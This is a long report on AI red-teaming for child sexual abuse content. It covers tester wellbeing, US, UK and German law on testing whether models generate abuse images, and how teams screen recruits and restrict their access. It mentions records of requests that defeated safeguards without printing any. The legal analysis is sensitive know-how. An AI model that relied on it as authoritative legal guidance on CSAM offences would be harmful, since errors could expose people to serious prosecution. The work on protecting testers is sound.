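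It is unclear how well counselling works. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress. The people who seek help are often the most unwell, which could hide a real benefit. Six in ten participants said the services made them feel valued or heard, and four in ten said their mental health had improved.

Worries about confidentiality had a much clearer link with distress. Moderators who had these worries had more distress and secondary trauma, and lower wellbeing. The worry itself may be harmful, or distressed people may have more to hide from an employer. Either way, the counsellor should work for an outside organisation, and the company should receive no names or notes. Pendse and colleagues recommend this separation, but nobody has tested it against in-house counselling.

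Managers can also mistake unused counselling for a sign that the work is safe. Gillespie and colleagues mention organisers who considered their public red-teaming event safe because nobody had used the therapists on call. The participants may have been fine, or unwilling to cross a crowded room to a therapist's table.

Some companies prefer to train people before they struggle. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators through a resilience programme that the outsourcing company TaskUs runs during paid hours. Over about a year, their average secondary traumatic stress score barely changed, going from 21.1 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.0, and satisfaction from helping others fell.

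The researchers work for TaskUs, which sells moderation, and their study had no control group. Only 131 moderators answered the last survey, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had quit. TaskUs also screens applicants psychologically, so these moderators may have been unusually resilient from the start. The results don't show whether the programme works well or does nothing. A company with thousands of moderators could find out by starting the programme six months later in half of its offices than in the rest.

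### After the job ends

Care usually ends with the contract, although the Kenyan diagnoses suggest that people may still need it afterwards. In the US police survey, 24 of 500 participants worked for agencies that offered exit interviews or debriefings, and nine worked for agencies that contacted people after they had left. Neither practice was clearly linked to mental health, but a link would have been hard to detect with so few people. Most participants were also still in the job, so they couldn't yet have benefited.

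Aftercare is therefore an untested recommendation. The ethical case for it is strong, because a company that profits from a risky test should not leave the tester to pay for treatment. The company could fund a fixed number of sessions over two years with a therapist the tester chooses, and check in after three months and again after a year. Contractors need this more than employees because they may have no other cover. Everyone should get the same offer, without having to prove that a particular conversation caused a symptom.

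### The right to refuse

Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. Warnings and opt-outs are common recommendations, and OpenAI lists informed consent among the things external testers should have. Nobody seems to have compared teams with and without a right to refuse. The nearest evidence comes from the US police survey, in which people with more control over the work they received had modestly fewer symptoms and better wellbeing. Only about a fifth of respondents said they had a lot of control.

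Refusal can also move the harm to somebody else. An engineer in China told Ren and colleagues that men on her company's red team had disliked testing for AI-generated pornography. Some moved to other work or resigned, and managers gradually gave the task to women, who they thought were less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one company, but the same thing could happen wherever refusing is riskier for some people than for others, as it probably is for interns and contractors.

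A company can guard against this by recording who gets the worst tests and by asking the whole team for volunteers before it assigns anyone. Every tester, not just survivors, should have the right to stop midway without risking future work. If nobody volunteers, the company should redesign the test, perhaps with software or a less graphic scenario, before it considers looking for someone who can't afford to refuse.

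## What the law allows testers to do

A retired detective may know which test would expose a fault in an image model but be legally unable to run it. If the model fails the test, it produces CSAM, and the detective has made an illegal image. The legal protection that covered the detective's police work doesn't extend to a job at an AI company. Lawful proxies avoid part of the problem, but they provide only indirect evidence of what a model could do.

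### The United States

US federal law on child sexual abuse images covers AI-generated images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real child, as well as altered images of identifiable children. Possessing one can bring up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the child shown is under 12. The law gives a defence to someone who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That might help a tester whose model produced one by accident, but a team that set out to produce them could hardly rely on it.

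The Constitution also gives red teams little protection. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that it protected a man's private possession of obscene AI-generated images in his home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. Prosecutors appealed. Even if the ruling survives, it concerns private possession at home, while a red team works for a company and has to share what it finds.

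In September 2025 Mithani reported that no federal rule protected companies or researchers who wanted to test directly whether a model could produce CSAM. Congress does not appear to have created one since.

The Stanford researchers who interviewed 52 people about AI-generated abuse material found that this legal risk hinders testing. Interviews can't show how many tests companies have dropped, and a company that didn't want to test could use the law as an excuse. But Thorn, which sells red teaming and so has a commercial reason to do more of it, also holds back. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that its staff would do more red teaming if they could, but that they don't know which parts of the work are legally risky.

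Thorn also depends on partners that are allowed to store and review CSAM. When one of its models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for a partner's feedback before they can improve it. A specialist may therefore wait weeks for someone else to examine a failure that the specialist could diagnose in an afternoon.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a co-author of the Stanford study, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, which would protect people from prosecution for specified testing done in good faith. She suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors, partly because offenders might pose as testers. She renewed the proposal in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to create sexualised images of women and children.

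The Grok scandal only partly supports her proposal. Many of the images showed real women partly undressed, and xAI could have found that failure lawfully by testing with photographs of consenting adults. A safe harbour would matter more for the images of children, which a company can't test for in the same way.

Pfefferkorn has also considered quicker remedies. The Department of Justice could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute this kind of testing. It did something similar in 2022, when it adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The president could issue an executive order instead. But a later administration can withdraw either one. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. A federal promise also wouldn't bind state prosecutors. Companies could negotiate private agreements with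 the department, but Pfefferkorn thinks this would not work for a whole industry.

The main political objection she has met in Congress is that a safe harbour would help big technology companies, which some members would rather punish. This objection has some merit if the companies get immunity and give nothing in return. Congress could answer it by protecting only companies that fix serious failures or report them to a regulator.

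Some states have already acted. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but Mithani points out that a state exception gives no protection against stricter federal law. A company that runs the test in Arkansas could therefore still face a federal charge.

Text carries less legal risk than images. The federal definition of child pornography covers only visual material, so an American tester can usually ask a chatbot for grooming advice and save the reply, although obscenity law can apply to some writing. It is therefore easier in the United States to lawfully employ an investigator who specialises in grooming than one who specialises in abuse images.

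### Britain's testing defence

In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). A Home Office paper from the same month, the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, describes companies as either legally blocked from such testing or at significant legal risk.

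British law already has a defence for someone who can prove that they needed to make an indecent image of a child to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A red team might qualify, but it would only find out at a trial, and few company lawyers would approve a test that risked prosecution.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to remove this uncertainty. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The defence can cover two kinds of work. Testers could investigate whether someone has built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, such as a model that offenders have trained on abuse images. They could also check whether an ordinary product can produce such material, which is what a developer's red team needs to know.

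The government has named the likely testers only in general terms. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says they could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and the Home Office paper adds civil servants. AISI expects ministers to authorise only "a small number of organisations". Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they will not vote on individual testers. The Home Office says it may need to change authorisations quickly. That is reasonable, but not having a vote leaves a sensitive choice almost entirely to ministers.

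The original Bill would have let ministers authorise tests only for child sexual abuse image-generators. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government was extending the power to cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming. Section 112 does this by listing the offences to which the defence can apply. The main ones in England and Wales are below, and Section 112 has separate lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

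| What a test might produce or require | Offence on the list |
| --- | --- |
| A realistic abuse image of a child | Making or possessing an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" |
| A drawn or cartoon-like abuse image | Possessing a prohibited image of a child |
| Advice on grooming | Possessing a "paedophile manual" |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing an extreme pornographic image |
| A fake intimate image of a real adult | Creating, requesting or sharing the image |
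| A copy of a model adapted to make abuse images | Possessing a child sexual abuse image-generator |

The list in section 112 already has gaps. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide to new pornography offences that began on 6 November, covers realistic images of strangulation or suffocation, of sex between certain relatives, and of sexual activity in which someone is, or pretends to be, under 16. Section 112 lists only the strangulation and suffocation offence. Unless ministers add the other two, a tester would have to rely on a general defence of having a legitimate reason for those offences.

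The last of these offences also makes some proxy tests riskier. A red team might avoid images of children by asking a model for adults dressed and posed as schoolchildren. If the result is pornographic and a reasonable person would think the people in it were real, possessing it may now be a crime in England and Wales.

Intimate images of adults are easier to test for, because the offences of creating or requesting fake ones concern images made without consent. Those offences took effect on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. A developer can test a nudifying feature with photographs of adults who have agreed, and keep the results secure. Since June 2026 it has also been a crime to make or supply a tool for creating such images, with a defence for anyone who took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. A developer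 that could face this charge therefore has a good reason to test and to keep records of the tests.

### Conditions and penalties

Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, change those conditions, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They can also charge testers fees to recover the cost of running the scheme, which a small charity could struggle to pay. The regulations may make it a crime to break a condition, punishable only by a fine. A fine seems mild compared with the sentences for the underlying offences, so the regulations need to settle whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence.

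AISI and the Home Office plan to design the conditions with industry, child safety organisations, police and academics. They want the conditions to prevent leaks, set clear limits on the testing and protect the researchers' wellbeing. If protecting wellbeing becomes a binding condition, an authorised organisation could lose its permission for neglecting its testers, which would be stronger protection than most red teamers have now.

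Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act became law, as section 255 requires. But they only give ministers the power to create the defence. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published any testing regulations or authorised anyone. Until it does, a British red team has no more protection than it had before the Act.

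The power also allows organisations to test but does not require it, so a developer that prefers not to know what its model can do will be free not to apply. At the time of the government's announcement, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the plan to go further.

### Written guidance on abuse

A red team that wants to expose fewer people to abuse content will rely more on written descriptions of how offenders behave, and UK law can apply to these too. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess an item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. An "item" can be anything that records information, so a spreadsheet or a saved chatbot reply could count.

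The 2015 offence did not cover guidance on making computer-generated images that look like photographs. According to the UK Government's factsheet, the IWF found guides to making abuse images with AI in 2023, and the gap meant the offence did not cover them. Section 75 of the new Act closes the gap and also covers guidance on making drawn images, while section 76 creates a similar offence in Scotland. As of August 2026, neither section had taken effect, though ministers have brought other parts of the Act into force.

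Much of a red team's paperwork should be legally safe, including lists of warning signs that help people recognise abuse and scenarios that describe an imagined offender without explaining how to commit the offence. Detailed documents carry more legal risk. A record of every request that made an image model fail would help the engineers who have to fix it, but it could also count as guidance on creating abuse images. So might a long interview with a former offender if nobody has removed the methods from it.

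The offence has three defences, but a tester who wrote the document or uses it every week could use only the defence of having a legitimate reason, which the accused person has to prove. The other two protect people who had not read the item and had no reason to suspect what it contained, and people who received it without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

The Act doesn't define "legitimate reason", so a court would have to consider the facts. A child safety specialist who opens the document only on a secure company system, for a test a manager has approved, should have a strong case. A consultant who still has a copy on a home laptop a year after the contract ended would have a weaker one. Someone with a conviction for child sexual abuse could find it very hard to persuade a jury, even if a company had asked him to write the document.

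Once the testing regulations exist, authorised testers should have a clearer defence, because section 111 covers work done "in connection with" testing as well as the tests themselves. A criminologist who interviews offenders for a developer but never tests anything may still have to rely on having a legitimate reason. The criminologist would reduce the legal risk by giving the developer only a summary with the methods removed.

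### When a test produces illegal material

In the United States, a company running an online service must report any apparent CSAM it learns of to NCMEC, the US clearing house. Under the REPORT Act of May 2024, it must also preserve what it reported for a year. Federal law generally protects the company from liability for reporting and preserving the material, but doesn't legalise the test that produced it. If the company produced the material on purpose, its report would give the authorities evidence against it.

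A company can use the Technology Coalition's template to tell NCMEC that the material came from a test, which also creates a record of the company's good faith. But the Coalition can't promise that a prosecutor will accept the explanation.

Britain also has new reporting rules. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports* describes 2026 regulations requiring certain services that let users share content to register with the National Crime Agency and report any child sexual exploitation and abuse content that they detect and have not already reported. These rules may not cover an image that an unreleased model produces on an isolated test computer. If so, ministers could make reporting a condition of every authorisation.

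If a company tests in both countries, its American staff may have to preserve an image that a colleague in London could be committing a crime by keeping. Testers can't be expected to work this out when the image appears, so they need written instructions beforehand on when to stop, whom to tell and what not to copy, even if they plan to use only lawful proxies.

### Germany

In Germany, for example, a developer may have little legal protection without a special rule. For *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed scenarios in which someone uses an AI model to generate realistic CSAM, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They concluded that the user who asks for the image is the main offender, and that the person responsible for the model may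 be guilty of helping. Companies can't commit crimes under German law, so the risk falls on individuals such as executives, independent developers and researchers.

A provider's guilt depends mainly on intent, which can include knowingly accepting the risk of abuse. Banning CSAM in the terms of use therefore doesn't protect a provider, and may help prosecutors show that the provider foresaw the risk. Up-to-date safeguards are a much better defence. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend red teaming as one of them.

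This is awkward for a developer, because a tester who deliberately obtains an abuse image does what the main offender does. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues don't analyse the tester's liability. The German criminal code exempts some handling of this material as part of official or professional duties, but it is unclear whether that exemption would protect a company's red team.

The legal risk to providers is also uncertain. Other German lawyers may disagree with the reading of the law by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, who knew of no criminal case against an AI provider over such images. They do mention a case from the early internet as a warning. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a two-year suspended sentence because users had reached CSAM through the service, but a higher court later overturned it.

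Moving the work abroad may not avoid these laws. German prosecutors can pursue these offences even when they happen in another country and involve no Germans. The British image-generator offence will also apply to some conduct overseas by UK nationals and companies. A company therefore has to consider each tester's nationality and place of residence, as well as where its servers are.

### Which recruits each regime lets in

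| Legal regime | Who could directly test whether a model produces CSAM | Who would remain outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal law now | Nobody on an ordinary company red team | Everyone, including former investigators |
| Pfefferkorn's proposal | A company's employees and contractors | Independent academics, volunteers and charities without a contract |
| UK law until regulations exist | Nobody with certainty | Anyone unwilling to rely on a defence at trial |
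| UK law under the planned scheme | Authorised developers, charities and officials | Everyone else, however expert |
| German law | Nobody with clear protection | Anyone who needs certainty before testing |

The current rules waste investigators' expertise the most, since many have spent years handling material that they can't lawfully produce in a test. The British scheme could let some of them use that expertise in testing if an authorised organisation hired them. Freelancers' position is less certain, because the regulations will have to specify whether an organisation's authorisation covers its contractors. Many abuse specialists work as consultants, so a scheme limited to permanent staff would exclude much of the available talent.

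Pfefferkorn's proposal would be simpler for consultants, who would need only a contract with the company. But it would shut out an academic who wanted to test a model without the developer's agreement. Independent testers are the most likely to publish an embarrassing result, and a law that protects only the developer's recruits would let the developer decide who tests its model. The British power is better in this respect, because ministers could authorise a charity or a government body that doesn't work for the company.

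Survivors, clinicians, and trust and safety staff can set priorities, review scenarios and grade most text without any of these protections, as long as the team checks the material first.

Neither Pfefferkorn's proposal, as she has described it, nor the British Act expressly excludes people with convictions. Under her proposal, a company could in principle bring in a man who had sexually abused children simply by signing a contract with him. British ministers could prevent this by requiring background checks for authorisation. In either country, a court order or the terms of his release might still forbid the work.

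## Screening recruits and limiting what they can reach

A job on a red team could give someone a respectable reason to write about child abuse. Under the planned British scheme, it might also let them produce abuse images lawfully. Mithani reports a fear that offenders would pose as trust and safety workers to get such legal protection. There appears to be no public record of anyone doing so on an AI red team. Offenders who only want images can already run an open model privately, but some offenders would want the red team's records of how to get past the safeguards on widely used products.

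Companies screen applicants to keep such people out, to find out who can do the job, and to avoid hiring people the work would make ill. People often call all of this "vetting", but a tool that serves one aim can be useless for another. For example, a man who has groomed children might score very well on a test of recognising grooming, and a retired detective with a spotless record may be close to a breakdown.

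### What record checks miss

A criminal-record check can only find people the authorities already know about. Sandler, Freeman and Socia's *Does a Watched Pot Boil?* examined arrests in New York State from 1986 to 2006. In about 94% of arrests for child molestation, the person arrested had no earlier conviction for a sexual offence that required registration.

Most people who use abuse images also seem to have no relevant record. *The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending* followed Swiss men caught with illegal images in a 2002 police operation. Only 4.8% had an earlier conviction for a sexual or violent offence, and 1% for abusing a child in person. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Child Pornography Offenses*, 74% of people sentenced in fiscal year 2025 had little or no criminal history of any kind. Many users never reach a court. Of the 90 people in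 *Individuals under voluntary treatment with sexual interest in minors* who had used abuse images but had not abused a child in person, only 16% had been convicted of an image offence.

An offender who joined a red team would probably want material or methods rather than contact with children. Record checks may be particularly bad at finding such people. *Understanding Variations Among Individuals With Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offences* (Baskurt, O'Donaghy and Babchishin, 2026) found that men with only image offences had fewer earlier offences than men who had also abused someone in person.

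A relevant conviction still indicates higher risk. In a nine-year US follow-up by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, police arrested 7.7% of released sex offenders for rape or sexual assault, compared with 2.3% of other released prisoners. A company should therefore look closely at an applicant with such a conviction, but it should treat a clean record as only weak evidence that an applicant is safe.

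Checks may also discourage people from applying. Of 4.2 million UK requests for criminal records in 2015, only 707 revealed sexual offences, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies. Nobody knows how many people stayed away because they expected a check. In *Evaluations of pre-employment screening practices for child-related work*, South, Shlonsky and Mildon (2015) reviewed 25 evaluations and found no rigorous test of whether screening reduces child sexual abuse. They think the deterrent effect may never be measurable.

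South and colleagues also list practical problems, including changed names, convictions in other countries, and delays that lead employers to let people start before the result arrives. A red team that hires testers in a dozen languages could easily face all of these problems.

Some background checks cover more than convictions. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Employment screening in aged care*, Australia's Working with Children Checks can cover dropped charges, relevant allegations and workplace disciplinary findings. In England and Wales, an enhanced check can include relevant police information. However, employers can request one only for roles specified in law, and an ordinary red-team job may not qualify.

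Even the wider checks depend on someone having reported a concern. Bravehearts' *Working with Children Checks* (2025) warns that the checks can give parents and organisations a false sense of security. Emma Hakansson, who leads a campaign to reform the Australian checks, writes in a report by Our Collective Experience Project (2025) that the adult who abused her held one.

Screeners can't learn much from how respectable a recruit seems, either. Childlight's *International Best Practice for Protecting Children from Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) reports on an online survey of 1,939 Australian men. Of the 316 who worked with children, 11.1% reported both a sexual interest in children and offending against them, compared with 3.8% of the other men. The offenders who worked with children were more likely to be older, married or living with a partner, and well paid. But 11.1% is only about 35 men,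 so a few careless or joking answers could change the figure noticeably. *Identifying the Demographic and Internet Use Characteristics of Technology-Facilitated Child Sex Offenders* found a similar link between offending and working with children in Australia, the UK and the US, though the two studies may share some survey data. A red team doesn't offer access to children, so it may not attract the same people.

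### References, interviews and work samples

References can reveal concerns that never led to a conviction. However, South and colleagues found that former employers often withhold such concerns, some because they don't want to accuse anyone without proof and others because they want a worrying employee to find another job quickly. Specific questions are harder to avoid. A company that wants to hire a former investigator could ask the police force whether it would let that person handle abuse material again, and whether anyone had raised concerns about how they handled it before.

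In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions, and the interviewers score the answers against criteria they set beforehand. The Victorian Government's *Ensure best practice screening and recruitment*, written for childcare employers, recommends including questions about child safety. On a red team, such questions might expose an applicant who sees nothing wrong with taking test records home, though they are much less likely to catch a practised liar.

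South and colleagues describe an American survey from the 1990s in which organisations that used interviews, reference checks and confirmation of education were almost as likely to identify unsuitable applicants as those that also checked criminal records. The published summary omits the number of organisations that took part, so this is weak evidence.

Interviews are better at judging competence. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-analysed decades of research on hiring and found that structured interview scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants do a small part of the job. These were mostly ordinary jobs, but a company should still learn more from either method than from the words "experience in child safety" on a CV.

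In a work sample for a red team, applicants could grade ten invented conversations, some of them harmless, and explain their grades. The sample should contain no method that works, because rejected applicants will remember what they read. A good score does not reveal an applicant's motives.

In 2013, 114 people applied for seven analyst posts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), according to its *Record applications for tough jobs* (2013). They answered set questions instead of sending CVs. Outside assessors interviewed candidates about their personal lives, attitudes and motives before the IWF's own staff interviewed them. Candidates also viewed abuse images before deciding whether they wanted the job, and any offer depended on a record check and a medical questionnaire. The IWF's *Internet Content Analyst (ICA) Recruitment Pack* (2024) adds a self-disclosure form and still bans CVs,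 for fairness.

This is a sensible model for an AI company because the outside interview assesses the candidate's motives and the viewing session tests whether they can bear the work. But the IWF hasn't published how many unsuitable people the process stops or how many good analysts it turns away.

### Predicting who will be harmed

There is little evidence that psychological tests before hiring protect people. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for remote workplace trauma* (Brooks, Guruswamy and Greenberg, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of people whose jobs exposed them to traumatic material. None had tested psychological screening before this kind of work. The closest was a Dutch study of police who support victims' families, in which having gone through a selection process made no significant difference to secondary traumatic stress.

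In a study that Brooks and colleagues cite, police who investigate online child exploitation considered selection important, and most wanted a more robust process. Their views don't show that stricter selection would predict who becomes ill. Opie, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *The usefulness of pre-employment and pre-deployment psychological screening for disaster relief workers*, had already looked for such evidence in another distressing job and found little.

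Screening is difficult partly because few recruits may develop the condition that a test is supposed to predict. *Predicting post-trauma stress symptoms from pre-trauma psychophysiologic reactivity* tested police and firefighters before they experienced a traumatic event. About 17% had been expected to develop PTSD afterwards, but none of the 99 who went through such an event met the full criteria, so any test that predicted PTSD in one of them would have been wrong.

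The job can also wear down people who were well when they started. *Trajectories of Mental Health Status Among Police Recruits in Sweden* notes that police recruits generally pass personality and medical tests and start out in good health, but that research on serving officers shows a marked decline.

Screening people who already do the job serves a different purpose, to find those who need help now. In *Risk factors for complex posttraumatic stress disorder in UK police*, 2,444 officers completed psychological screening, 89% of them as routine. Four per cent screened positive for PTSD and another 7% for complex PTSD, which also involves lasting problems with emotions and relationships. The IWF gives everyone who sees criminal images a full psychological assessment each year. Brooks and colleagues found no demonstrated benefit from periodic assessments, so a company that offers them still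 needs the other protections for testers.

Applicants may be better able to judge what they can bear if they know what the work is like. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Is this the UK's toughest job?* describes a psychological assessment followed by an image-viewing session. In November 2026, its *IWF Careers* page offered a similar experience to candidates for a senior technology post that involves only occasional viewing.

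An AI company can't lawfully show applicants illegal images in a viewing session, but it could pay them to spend an afternoon reading realistic test conversations, with the methods removed, and let them withdraw without giving a reason. One afternoon can't show how someone will feel after six months, and an applicant who badly needs the money may accept the job regardless. Nobody seems to have tested whether such sessions reduce later illness, but they do make consent better informed.

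### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to join a red team, and 10 of them want abuse material or methods. A check flags 8 of those 10 and misses 2, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. About six out of seven flagged applicants are therefore not seeking abuse material or methods.

Real screening tools may be less accurate. In 2012, Gene Abel and colleagues published a test meant to identify secret child abusers among applicants to child-service organisations. According to South and colleagues, it would catch 50% of abusers and wrongly flag 10% of applicants. The table applies both sets of figures to the same 1,000 people and assumes that the company then picks 20 recruits at random from those who pass.

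| | Invented check | Abel's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with bad intent caught | 8 | 5 |
| Applicants with bad intent missed | 2 | 5 |
| Other applicants wrongly flagged | About 50 | 99 |
| Share of flagged people with bad intent | 14% | 5% |
| Chance that the team of 20 includes someone with bad intent | 4% | 11% |

Without any check, that chance would be about 18%, so even a poor check reduces the risk. But if 25 companies each hired 20 people using the hypothetical check, about one company would probably hire someone it should have kept out. A record check alone could do much worse. If the 10 had the same histories as the people arrested for child molestation in New York, a search for earlier sexual convictions would find fewer than one of them on average.

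The figure of 10 in 1,000 is a guess. If only one of the 1,000 applicants had bad intentions, the hypothetical check would still wrongly flag about 50 people. A flag should therefore lead to further questions, not automatic rejection. Since some people with bad intentions will pass any check, the company also has to limit what each recruit can reach.

### Limits on access

The basic rule is to give people access only to what their current task requires. Someone who writes scenarios doesn't need to see the outputs, and someone who grades outputs doesn't need a list of every request that defeated the safeguards. Separating the two jobs makes it harder for one person to leave with both a method and proof that it works. But scenario writers learn from seeing what happened, so a colleague can give them a summary with the harmful details removed.

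Two people can work together on the riskiest tests. Partners should change from time to time, since a fixed pair may stop checking each other or collude. Pairing also doubles the number of people exposed to the outputs, so for less risky tests, a second person could instead approve the plan and review the log afterwards.

A log records who opened which files, who ran which tests, and when. It does little good unless someone outside the team reads it. It also protects honest testers, who may later have to explain why they asked a chatbot for harmful content. The log should refer to that content without reproducing it, because a log that contained it would be another target for theft.

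Testers should keep no private copies. IWF analysts work only from the office because they view criminal material, but many red teamers work from home. A company can give home workers a remote system that blocks downloads, but it can't stop them photographing a screen or remembering what they saw. Fixing a weakness quickly is the best protection against a tester who remembers it, although this won't work for a model that people have already downloaded.

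Access should end on the day a contract ends or a task changes, and the company should be able to suspend it as soon as a serious concern arises. The Victorian Government found that its state's law mostly didn't let officials suspend a person's clearance to work with children during an investigation, while New South Wales could impose an immediate interim bar. A company can write the power to suspend access into its contracts. Suspending a person's access while keeping them on full pay protects the red team without treating the person as guilty.

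These limits should apply to everyone, including contractors, managers and the engineers who run the storage systems. Childlight examined seven cases of sexual abuse in childcare and found that offenders had exploited weak oversight of casual, agency and trainee staff. In several cases, the organisation had failed to act on earlier warnings, and offenders were often detected through police investigations of online abuse rather than internal safeguards. Childcare is very different from software testing, but AI companies also use many short-term workers. Contractors need a named person outside their own team to report concerns to, and a promise that they won't lose their contract for doing so.

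### Fair treatment of applicants

Discrimination law limits what a company may ask about health. In Britain, an employer generally can't ask health questions before offering someone a job, except for specific purposes such as finding out whether the applicant can do an essential part of it. US employers must generally wait until they have made a conditional offer, and must then ask the same questions of everyone entering that kind of job. A company that wants a psychological assessment before then needs legal advice. Rejecting someone for past depression would also be hard to justify, because there is little evidence that such tests predict harm. A different schedule or a text-only role might make rejection unnecessary.

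Companies should not ask applicants whether they are survivors. The answer could reveal a health condition and doesn't show whether the applicant can do the work. It could also make an interviewer suspect the applicant's motives. Most survivors never abuse anyone, so an interviewer who treated a history of abuse as a warning sign would wrongly suspect many people. This is true even though, in Childlight's survey, men who worked with children and had offended reported more adverse childhood experiences than other men who worked with children.

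Criminal records need individual judgement too. In Britain, many convictions become "spent" after a set period, and most employers must then ignore them, except when hiring for some sensitive jobs. In the United States, a blanket ban on hiring people with records can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a racial group without a good business reason. In 2012 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advised employers to consider the seriousness of the offence, the time since then and the nature of the job. The Trump administration has since given such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

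These factors work well for red teams because they distinguish a recent conviction for possessing abuse images, which is directly relevant, from an old one for shoplifting. A company should read the details of each conviction rather than rely on the name of the offence. The SMART Office's *Adult Sex Offender Recidivism*, a US government review, points out that sexual offences vary widely and that plea bargaining can leave someone with a conviction that hides a sexual motive.

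Time matters in screening because the risk of reoffending usually falls. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that about 3 in 10 released sex offenders were arrested in their first year out of prison, compared with nearly 1 in 6 in their ninth. These were arrests for any crime, so they don't show how fast the risk of another sexual offence falls. For someone who has sexually abused children, time may justify an interview or an unrelated job, but concerns about relapse still count against giving them probing or grading work.

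Screening will often turn up old convictions. About three quarters of UK disclosures in 2015 concerned convictions more than ten years old, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies. Before rejecting anyone, a company should show them what it found and let them respond, since the record may be incomplete or belong to someone else with the same name.
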